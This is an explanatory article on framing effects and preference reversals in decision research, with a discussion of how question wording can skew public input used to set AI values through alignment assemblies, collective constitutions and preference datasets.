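# Preference reversals under equivalent wordings and public input to AI values

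## What framing reversals are and how the public is asked about AI values

In a framing reversal, people favour one option when a question is worded one way and a different option when it is worded in another, equivalent way. Psychologists have studied such reversals for more than forty years, mostly with questions about money, medicine and risk. The reversals now matter for artificial intelligence too, because developers and civic groups ask the public how AI systems should behave and use the answers to write rules for those systems or to train them.

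The standard example is the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. Under Programme A, "200 people will be saved". Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose A, the sure option. Another 155 respondents read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose C, the sure option.

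C is the same programme as A, since 400 deaths among 600 people leave 200 alive, and D is the same as B. Mandel and Kapler (2018) note in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* that some readers take "200" to mean "at least 200", which puts the equivalence in some doubt. The gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

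How many people did the wording move? Each respondent answered only one version, so the experimenters never watched anyone change an answer. A lower bound still follows if chance decided who read which version. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from sampling error, and each group's result then estimates what everybody would have answered under that wording. Let *a* be the share who would choose the sure option under both wordings, *b* the share who would choose it only when the question mentions lives saved, and *c* the share who would choose it only when the question mentions deaths. Then:

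- *a* + *b* = 72%
- *a* + *c* = 22%
- so *b* − *c* = 50%

Since *c* cannot be negative, *b* is at least 50%, so at least half the respondents would have switched from the sure option to the gamble. The total share who switched could be much higher. If *a* were zero, 94% would have changed their answer in one direction or the other.

The article's main text mentions only "a second group of respondents" and does not say how the students were divided into groups, so random assignment is an assumption here. With about 150 people in each group, the 50-point difference has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

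Later experiments found the same effect, usually smaller. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, ran the disease problem twice with Princeton undergraduates. Two replications from 2019, *Online panels in social science research* and *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, used people who take surveys online, many of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The last column below shows the subtraction for each result.

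| Experiment | Sure option, "saved" wording | Sure option, "die" wording | Smallest share who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, students | 72% | 22% | 50% |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, first study | 72% | 32% | 40% |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, second study, first answers | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| *Online panels in social science research*, Mechanical Turk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7% |
| *Online panels in social science research*, Prime Panels (a survey recruitment service) | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6% |
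| *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, standard sample | 76.3% | 44.0% | 32.3% |
| *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, inexperienced participants | 64.0% | 27.6% | 36.4% |

The famous "half" is therefore at the high end. A minimum of between a quarter and two fifths is a safer figure, and it is still large enough to turn a majority for one option into a majority for the other, as it did in every row.

### Preference and the two kinds of invariance

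In economics and decision theory, a preference is a ranking. Someone who prefers A to B ranks A above B, and so picks A when both are on offer. The theory requires the ranking to depend only on the options themselves. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, divides this requirement into two parts. **Description invariance** requires that preferences not depend on how the same options are described. **Procedure invariance** requires that they not depend on the method of asking, such as choosing, rating or pricing. In the standard model, people maximise utility, a single number for how much they value each option. If either kind of invariance fails, the same option would need two numbers, so, as Slovic points out, the person's choices no longer fit the model.

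In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman let the person choosing determine whether two descriptions are equivalent. If that person would, on reflection, see both as describing the same problem, then both should lead to the same choice, even without that reflection. Tversky and Kahneman regard this principle, called invariance, as the most secure of those behind the theory of rational choice. Many theorists have questioned or rejected some of the other principles, but they take invariance so much for granted that they seldom state it as an axiom.

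The disease problem violates description invariance. Slovic's review also describes a violation of procedure invariance, from an experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered two bets, each of which gains nine chips on average. The first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. When participants chose between the bets, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the second about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% asked more for the second. The bets were described the same way in both tasks, so this is a procedure reversal, a change in which option is favoured when the method of asking changes.

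Slovic's own conclusion, as the title suggests, is that people often construct a preference while answering.

### One person's flip and a group's shift

The casino participants answered both questions, so the experimenters could see individuals contradict themselves. Most framing experiments cannot show this because they give each wording to a different group and compare percentages. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) calls this design the traditional approach in experimental economics. It measures the shift between groups, which can differ from the total number of people who would switch their answer in either direction.

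A group can keep the same favourite while many of its members change theirs. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper reports an experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which some respondents read survival rates for two lung cancer treatments, surgery and radiation therapy, and others read death rates for the same treatments. Radiation therapy was chosen by 18% under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording. Most respondents chose surgery under both wordings, yet by the subtraction used above, and again assuming random assignment, at least 26% would have switched treatments. In principle, even more switching could go undetected. If half of a population flipped from yes to no when the wording changed and the other half flipped from no to yes, both surveys would report 50%, and an analyst comparing them would find no effect although everyone had changed their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong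 argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that, for moral questions, comparisons between groups cannot by themselves give an accurate estimate of how far framing affects people's judgements.

The obvious remedy is to give the same people both wordings, but their first answer can influence their second. In the second study by LeBoeuf and Shafir, 292 students answered both wordings of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programmes. Some 72% gave the same answer twice, while 21% switched in the predicted direction and 7% in the opposite direction, a net shift of 14 points. But the students' first answers, given before they had seen a second version, differed by 32 points between the two wordings. Answering one version evidently led many students to repeat their answer on the second.

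LeBoeuf and Shafir found that students who scored high on a scale of how much they enjoy effortful thinking were more consistent across the two versions than low scorers (79% against 65%). But the wording of the first version they saw swayed both groups equally. The high scorers were better at noticing that they had seen the question before. If they had started with the other wording, many of them would presumably have chosen the other option both times. A person who gives the same answer under every wording tested (a *consistent chooser*) may hold a firm preference, or may be sticking to the answer the first wording led them to.

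Noticing the conflict does not always resolve it. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the reversal persists even when the same respondents answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents were typically puzzled when confronted with their conflicting answers. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version, but they also wanted to be consistent.

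### Three ways of asking the public about AI

An **alignment assembly** is an organised process in which members of the public give input on how AI should behave or be governed. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, ran several pilots in 2023, and CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* lists the core question of each. One pilot gathered input from people at the White House's Summit for Democracy. Another, with the AI company OpenAI, asked the US public which risks and harms of language models to measure and reduce. It produced a ranked list of risks, which CIP intended for use in testing models, deciding on their release and drafting regulation. A company or government decides what to do with an assembly's advice.

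A **collective constitution** is a written list of principles for an AI system, drawn from public contributions and votes. CIP and the AI developer Anthropic asked a thousand Americans, selected to represent the population, what behavioural principles the public wants AI to follow, then trained a model on the resulting document. Because the public's answer reaches the model as written text, wording matters both in what participants read and in what they produce.

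A **preference dataset** is a collection of human ratings or comparisons of AI responses, used to train or evaluate models. The people who provide them, called annotators, judge particular pieces of text instead of general principles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two responses and mark the better one, or rate a single response. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Developers then adjust the language model until it produces responses that the reward model scores highly. Some datasets collect judgements on requests instead of responses. For *PluriHarms* (2026), for example, annotators based in the United States judged how harmful prompts were. Comparing two responses and scoring each one separately are different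 procedures, so the casino result gives as much reason for caution here as the disease problem does.

The channels can overlap. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives general principles for AI from survey answers in the existing preference dataset PRISM. It also shows that what people bring up can vary with the form of the question. Tone came up in 25.5% of the PRISM records, where people described in general terms what they wanted from AI, but in only 3.6% of the records in another dataset, where annotators gave reasons for preferring one concrete response to another. Both the people and the questions differed, so this comparison doesn't test invariance. Still, a developer who used only one of the datasets would get a different idea of what the public cares about than a developer who used only the other.

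In all three channels, somebody has to choose the wording of the question, and people with a stake in the answer have long understood that the wording matters. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article describes a debate over whether shops should pass the cost of card payments on to customers. The prices would be the same under either name, but the credit-card industry's representatives asked that any price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge, because customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

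In the disease problem, an official who favoured the sure programme could print the "saved" version and report 72% support for it, while a colleague who favoured the gamble could print the "die" version and report 78% support for that. Both would have counted honestly. A larger or more representative sample would not expose the problem, since it would only measure the response to one wording more precisely. An official with no favourite would still have to print one version, and might never learn that the other would have produced the opposite majority. If wording also decided the public's choice between two ways for an AI system to behave, whoever wrote the question might be choosing the values the system applies in every conversation.

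## When two wordings say the same thing

That danger exists only if the two wordings express the same question. If they express different questions, a person can say yes to one and no to the other without contradiction. Description invariance rules out a reversal only between equivalent descriptions, and "equivalent" can mean at least three things.

Two statements have **logical equivalence** if no possible situation makes one true and the other false, as with "the glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty." Logically equivalent statements also have **information equivalence** if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. They have **reason equivalence** if, in addition, they bring the same considerations to mind. Statements can meet the first two standards without meeting the third. Suppose a town announces either that its library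 will serve readers on Sundays or that its librarians will work on Sundays. Even if everyone knows that both sentences describe the same plan and that the mayor chose between them at random, the first makes people think of the convenience and the second of the lost day off.

Framing researchers have usually checked only for logical equivalence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, introduced information equivalence because they considered logical equivalence too weak a standard for judging anyone irrational.

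### What a listener learns from "half full"

Speakers can describe the level in a glass accurately in many ways, and they don't choose among them at random. People are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty earlier than if it was full. A listener can therefore infer something about the glass's history from the wording. What a listener can learn from a speaker's choice of wording, beyond its literal content, is called *information leakage*.

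The arithmetic is short. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, 40% of participants chose "half full" when the earlier level had been low, and 21% when it had been high. Take 200 glasses, 100 with each history. At those rates, speakers would call 61 of them half full (40 + 21), and 40 of the 61, or 66%, would have started low. They would call the other 139 half empty, and 60 of those, or 43%, would have started low. A listener who began with even odds should thus move to 66% on hearing "half full" and to 43% on hearing "half empty". In general, if speakers are more likely to say "A" when some background fact C holds than when it doesn't, and "B" is the only alternative, then

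P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

Most speakers in that study preferred "half empty" whatever the history. The inference needs only a difference between the two rates.

Listeners pick up the hint. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which participants had one full glass and one empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from the full glass into the empty one, then asked some to place "a half-full cup" on a marked square and others to place "a half-empty cup" there. Either glass would have met the request. Participants who heard "half-empty" chose the glass that had started full more often than those who heard "half-full". The same happened with quarters and three-quarters, and follow-up questionnaires showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about.

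The same reasoning applies to more important decisions. "A 20% mortality rate" is logically equivalent to "an 80% survival rate", but people describing a treatment mention mortality more often when it is higher than usual. A patient who doesn't know the usual rate therefore has reason to take the word "mortality" as a bad sign. Sher and McKenzie also had participants describe either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one, both with the same success rate. Participants were more likely to report the brilliant team's rate as a rate of success, so a manager who thinks better of a team after hearing about its successes is using evidence.

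Sher and McKenzie write that they do not know whether this excuses the respondents in the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, they showed people both programmes with all the outcomes stated, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Talk of lives saved is therefore some evidence that the speaker favours the sure programme. But these speakers tended to describe the gamble as a chance that people would be saved and a chance that they would die, so the result may not carry over to the original problem, which uses one term throughout.

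Even when a wording does carry a hint, the hint may be evidence only about the speaker. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 Americans a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. Half read that girls do "just as well as" boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read the reverse. Participants then had to say which sex was naturally more skilled. Those who were better at detecting such hints on a separate test were more likely to pick the sex that the report had made the standard. Awareness of the comparison seemed to weaken its effect. Among the 71% who said the comparison itself had influenced their judgement, 51% picked boys after the first wording and 29% after the second. Among everyone else, the figures were 77% and 35%. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people can notice an implied message and decline to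 believe it.

This limits how far leakage can excuse preference reversals in public input. A respondent may correctly infer the organiser's view from the wording, but that is a poor reason to agree with it when the organiser is asking to learn what the respondent thinks.

### Hearing "200" as "at least 200"

The two wordings of the disease problem may not even be logically equivalent. The gamble's description covers all 600 people, but the sure programme's description covers only the 200 who are saved in the "saved" version and only the 400 who die in the "die" version.

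Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many readers fill this gap by treating the number as a minimum, as people often do in ordinary speech. Suppose a reader takes "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and expects about 250. The sure programme beats the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If the same reader takes "400 will die" to mean at least 400 and expects about 450, the sure programme saves only 150 and the gamble is better. Preferring the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other would then be coherent.

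In a 2014 experiment, Mandel gave participants a scenario about 600 people in a war zone and asked how they read the numbers. Some 64% said "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among the "at least" readers. When Mandel completed the description ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share of "at least" readings fell to 24%, and the wording no longer had a detectable effect on choices. Mandel also cites a version by Jou and colleagues which explains that there are only enough vaccines for 200 people. Readers of that version mostly took "200 saved" as a maximum and "400 die" as a minimum, which describe the same outcome, and the wording made no difference to their choices.

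One weakness of the design is that participants reported their reading after they had chosen, so some may have settled on "at least" to make sense of their choice. Adding "exactly" to the problem is a more direct test, but the results conflict. In Mandel's experiment, the gap between the two wordings halved. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, replied that the reduction was not statistically significant. They repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition, compared with Mandel's 38, and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". They also reported results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the "exactly" version in class every year.

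Mandel later moved closer to their position. Mandel and Kapler ran two experiments with over 500 participants, using "exactly" in a version about a failed investment. They still found an effect, though it was somewhat smaller than usual, and they attributed the earlier null result to its small sample. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four scenarios each. Some saw the standard descriptions, and others saw ones that stated every outcome of both options.

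| Experiment | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes, "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Mandel and Kapler, students, "exactly" | 75% | 51% | 24 |
| Mandel and Kapler, online, "exactly" | 65% | 48% | 17 |
| DeKay, standard descriptions | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
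| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |

So the "at least" reading cannot be the whole explanation. It may not even account for all of the drop in DeKay's experiment, because a complete description settles what the number means and also mentions the saved and the dead in both versions. The remaining 10 points may come from the force of particular words. In the model that best removed this leftover effect, "400 people will not be saved" counts as milder than "no people will be saved".

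In DeKay's sample, most people chose the sure option under both wordings, and by a comfortable margin when the descriptions were complete. An organiser who includes the missing half of each option can therefore expect a smaller gap between the wordings, and the same option may win under both.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg published a comparison of two questions, one asking whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy and the other whether it should forbid them. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* reproduces the questions, and CBS News reports the results. Seventy-five per cent would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54% would "forbid" them. A majority opposed the speeches under either wording. But if the groups asked each question were otherwise alike, at least 21% of respondents would have refused both to allow the speeches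 and to forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and again found more people willing to "not allow" than to "forbid".

The questions seem logically equivalent when applied to a law, since whatever the law does not allow, it forbids. In everyday use they can differ. A city can decline to give a speaker a permit or a hall without passing a ban, and a respondent might want that. Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. That would be a failure of reason equivalence, because the word reminds people of something they care about.

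Holleman, a Dutch linguist, offers a less dramatic account. Holleman (1999) ran two experiments, on environmental issues and on ethnic groups, to find out whether the difference arises when respondents work out their attitude or when they turn it into a yes or a no. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) places it at the second step, where people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb. Suppose someone's opposition to the speeches is 6 on a scale of 10. This person would say "yes, forbid" only at 8 or above, because it sounds severe, but would say "no, don't allow" at 5 or above, because it sounds milder. They therefore answer no to both questions without changing their mind.

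If Holleman is right, 75% and 54% are each the share of people who oppose the speeches strongly enough to say so when the question uses a particular verb, and neither is the true level of opposition. An organiser can accurately report that 54% want the speeches banned, provided that a ban is what the organiser has in mind.

### The child bonus and the childless surcharge

In *Choice and Consequence* (1984), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a harder case that he used to put to students. He asked whether a tax reduction for having children should be larger for rich parents than for poor ones, and the students thought this outrageous. Schelling then pointed out that the law could just as well take a family with children as its starting point and charge childless couples extra. He asked whether poor childless couples should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones, and the students objected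 to that too.

Invented figures show the trouble.

| Couple | Tax without children | Tax with children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $20,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Poor | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The last column gives the rich twice as large a bonus for having children as the poor, which looks unfair. Calling the same amounts a surcharge on the childless makes them look fair, since the rich then pay twice as large a surcharge, but it doesn't change what any couple pays. The bonus and the surcharge are both the difference in tax between couples with and without children, so no tax table can satisfy a person who wants the bonus to be no larger for the rich than for the poor and the surcharge to be larger for the rich.

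The respondents have a partial defence. "Surcharge" can suggest a new charge on top of today's taxes, and someone who pictures that is thinking of a different policy. The choice of starting point may also hint at which kind of household the lawmaker thinks is normal. Neither excuse holds once respondents have seen the table. Anyone who still holds both opinions then has a principle about the words "bonus" and "surcharge", and has not yet decided what the four couples should pay. One steady attitude could explain both answers in the case of "forbid" and "not allow", but not in this one.

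### Knowing that both descriptions fit

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some preference reversals by people who know that both descriptions fit the same thing. One example, from *Rational framing effects* (2022), is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and his people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He also knows that to follow Artemis's will is to murder her. He therefore ranks one act both above and below the same alternative, which is incoherent under standard theory. Bermúdez replies that each description brings out something of real value, a commander's duty or a father's, and that a king who saw only one of them would understand his situation less well.

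Critics have challenged Bermúdez's argument on several grounds. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, accept that such flips can be rational but offer a simpler explanation, that preferences may be incomplete. Description invariance presupposes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either ranks one higher or is indifferent, and they doubt that rationality requires this. Agamemnon may have no overall ranking yet, in which case each description shows only which option one of his values favors. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds the case unconvincing and complains that Bermúdez hardly examines whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they are not, the experiments support no conclusion about rationality either way. Thibodeau and Holmes (2022), with a co-author,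 object that Bermúdez concentrates on a lone decision-maker and neglects conversation, where ordinary inference from a speaker's words explains many of the effects. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez claims too little, since rational framing effects may also occur in many of the classic experiments.

Sher and McKenzie's version seems the most useful for anyone collecting opinions. Agamemnon can reasonably feel both pulls, but he must sail or stay. Because he knows there is only one act, it makes sense to ask him which he prefers all things considered. If he says he can't decide, that answer would record his view better than either of his two rankings alone.

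### A test for organisers

*Evoked Reference Sets*, a paper on choices between gambles, recommends asking what information a change in presentation might convey, and whether that information is enough to explain what people did. For a pair of survey statements, the advice can become a procedure:

1. Write out what would happen under each answer, case by case, as in the tax table. If both answers can be carried out together, there is no contradiction to explain.
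2. Ask a few people to put each statement in their own words and to guess which answer its author hopes for.
3. Rewrite both statements so that they cover every case, keeping the words under suspicion. Give the two versions to new groups, and tell everyone that chance decided which version they would read.
4. If a gap remains, show people both versions together and ask whether they see any difference that matters to them.

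If the rewriting removes the gap between the answers, the question was at fault, because the original respondents were answering what they had heard. If people point to a difference and stand by it, the reversal is a reasonable response to a difference in meaning, and the organiser should ask about that difference directly. If they agree that nothing they care about differs, but still give answers that no policy could satisfy together, their answers are at fault. Even that is weak evidence of how well they decide elsewhere. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* warns that breaking a rule of rationality in a contrived experiment does not show that people do badly in ordinary conditions.

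The new groups must be large. The margin of error on the gap is about 22 points with 38 people per wording and about 7 points with 400, so a pilot with only 38 per wording could easily miss a substantial effect.

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant, and a worker asks it how to apply for a job elsewhere. An organiser tests two statements about what the assistant should do. 70% of respondents agree with "The assistant should keep the worker's question private from the employer", and 45% agree with "The assistant should hide the worker's question from the employer".

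The organiser lists three cases: the employer never asks, requests a summary of how staff use the assistant, or demands to know whether this worker is leaving. People who put "keep private" in their own words say that the assistant doesn't pass the worker's question on, while people who reword "hide" say that it would lie to a manager who asked. Several also guess from "hide" that the organiser disapproves. The organiser adds the same sentence to both versions: "If a manager asks, the assistant says that it does not discuss what staff have asked it, and it never lies." If agreement among the new groups is 66% and 64%, the original survey question was at fault, and much of the opposition to "hide" was probably opposition to lying.

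Suppose instead that the new figures are 68% and 50%. After seeing both versions, some people explain that "hide" reminded them that the employer pays for the assistant and may have a right to know how staff use it. The wording with "private" had obscured this reason, and the organiser can now ask everyone whether paying for the assistant gives the employer that right. Others say that the two statements require the same conduct and that it makes no difference who pays, yet they still agree with one and reject the other. To satisfy them, the assistant would have to both keep the question from the manager and pass it on.

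## Why people give inconsistent answers

People who give contradictory answers about an AI assistant might be guessing because they have no opinion. They might tend to agree with any statement they read. Or they might form an opinion as they answer, based on whatever reasons the wording brings to mind. An organiser who looks only at the answers can easily confuse these explanations, which differ in how much an answer reveals about the person's values.

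### Choosing the safer bet, pricing the long shot

Some of the best evidence that people work out preferences as they go comes from experiments with gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. Earlier work had suggested that people look mainly at the probabilities when choosing between bets and mainly at the money when pricing one, so Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that many people would choose the safer bet but price the long shot higher.

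In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each of six pairs, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) priced the long shot higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was rare. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. These ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

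Could they simply have been careless? The answers divided as follows.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose that each student has one true favourite in a pair, that a share *p* of them truly prefer the safer bet, and that they slip at a rate *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. Multiply the two consistent cells together and subtract the product of the two inconsistent ones. In this model the result equals *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*). Next, add the consistent cells and subtract the inconsistent ones, which gives (1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*). Dividing the first result by the second removes the slips:

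*p*(1 − *p*) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29

But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, its value at *p* = ½. Sampling error might explain a small excess, but if *p* were ½, the two kinds of reversal would have to be equally common. Their rates were 42.5% and 3.1%, so slips alone cannot have produced these answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to make people as careful as possible. Fourteen students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They made every decision three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes.

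In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student was offered a choice between two bets three times. All three times, he chose a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, but the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. Someone who holds to all these answers can lose points without playing either bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550, lets him swap it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He has lost 150 points, owns neither bet, and should be willing to repeat the trades. Of the 11 students they interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing how these trades would lose them points. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how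 they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, usually by too little. The long shot has the bigger prize and needs the bigger adjustment, so people overprice it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss affected only which bet people chose, and the size of the prize affected only how they priced the bets. One student told them that the two tasks "gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

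### Economists try to make the reversals go away

Procedure reversals threatened the standard economic model. Slovic recounts that in 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They listed 13 objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They raised the incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the study, but the reversals persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found reversals in a casino, even with bets that lose money on average.

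Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people faced the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. People who answer a survey about AI don't get repeated attempts, feedback or a financial penalty for inconsistency.

A reversal could still occur either because a person's choices are circular or because their prices don't match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two in 1990 by adding a sum of cash as an option. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then offers a choice between $4 and each bet. If the person takes the $4 over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot relative to their own choices. If they take the long shot over the $4, and the $4 over the safer bet, their choices are circular,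 because they first chose the safer bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, while nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

Preferences also reverse on questions of public policy. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer lives at a lower cost per life. Other respondents saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Filling in the number requires people to say how much money a life is worth, which they can avoid when choosing by deciding that lives come first.

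Slovic concludes that when decisions are important, complex or unfamiliar, people form their preferences while answering rather than recalling existing ones. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a **constructed preference**. It depends on which considerations the question brings to mind, and a new wording can change those just as a new task can. This can explain both framing reversals and procedure reversals.

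### People with no opinion

Political scientists noticed that many people change their answers even when the wording stays the same. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

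Converse also noticed that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If opinions had been changing gradually, the second answers should have predicted the third better. Converse inferred that most people either have a fixed opinion or answer at random. An answer from someone with no opinion on the matter is called a **non-attitude**.

In Converse's model, some people hold fixed opinions and the rest pick between two answers at random, so a person with no opinion can still answer consistently. If a share *f* of people hold fixed opinions, the share giving the same answer twice is *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. The typical result of 65% therefore implies that *f* = 30%. Of every 20 people, 13 would answer consistently, six because they had an opinion and seven by chance. Even after three interviews, 37% of the people who had never changed their answer would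 be guessers.

The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted answers to the other questions less well. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to questions about it, which supports Converse's view that the inconsistency came from the respondents and not from poorly written questions.

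Others, such as the political scientist Christopher Achen, blamed the questions. Achen argued that people have stable attitudes but answer inconsistently because they can't tell what a vague question means. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) describe the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions". They think both sides overlook the possibility that people hold conflicting views on an issue.

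### Answering from a sample of reasons

Zaller and Feldman used a national telephone survey in which people answered three policy questions and talked about them, in two interviews a month apart. Some respondents had to say what each side of a question brought to mind before they answered it. Over the two interviews, about two thirds of this group gave at least one reason for each side.

One respondent, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had at least two opinions about spending, and each interview brought out a different one.

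In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) assume that most people have reasons, which they call *considerations*, for favouring each side of most issues. In their model, people who are asked a question recall a few considerations and answer according to the average. They are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

Take the town that might open its library on Sundays. Suppose a resident holds ten considerations, five for the plan and five against, recalls three at random and sides with the majority. If the town says that the library will serve readers on Sundays, convenience comes to mind more easily, and each consideration recalled has a 60% chance of being favourable. The resident agrees if all three are favourable or exactly two are:

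0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 65%

If the town instead says that librarians will work on Sundays, the chance that each consideration is favourable might fall to 40%, which would lower the chance of agreement to about 35%. The resident still holds the same ten considerations. In a town full of such residents, the first wording would produce a majority of almost two to one for Sunday opening, and the second an equally large majority against it.

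Thinking longer does not necessarily make answers more consistent. If the resident recalled nine considerations instead of three, with the same 60% and 40% chances, agreement would be 73% under one wording and 27% under the other. Further thought reduces the gap only if it brings to mind considerations that the wording had made less prominent. A resident who considered all ten would see that they were evenly balanced.

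The model also explains why people change their answers when the wording stays the same. If the resident were asked twice about serving readers, the two answers would match only 54% of the time (0.648² + 0.352²), slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. And if people's considerations stay the same for years, their first answers will predict their third answers as well as their second answers do. People with plenty of opinions can therefore produce the same pattern that Converse took as a sign of guessing.

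A Cold War experiment shows how recent thoughts can affect people's answers. When asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37% of respondents said yes. Among respondents who had first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. The first question presumably made them think about fairness between the two countries.

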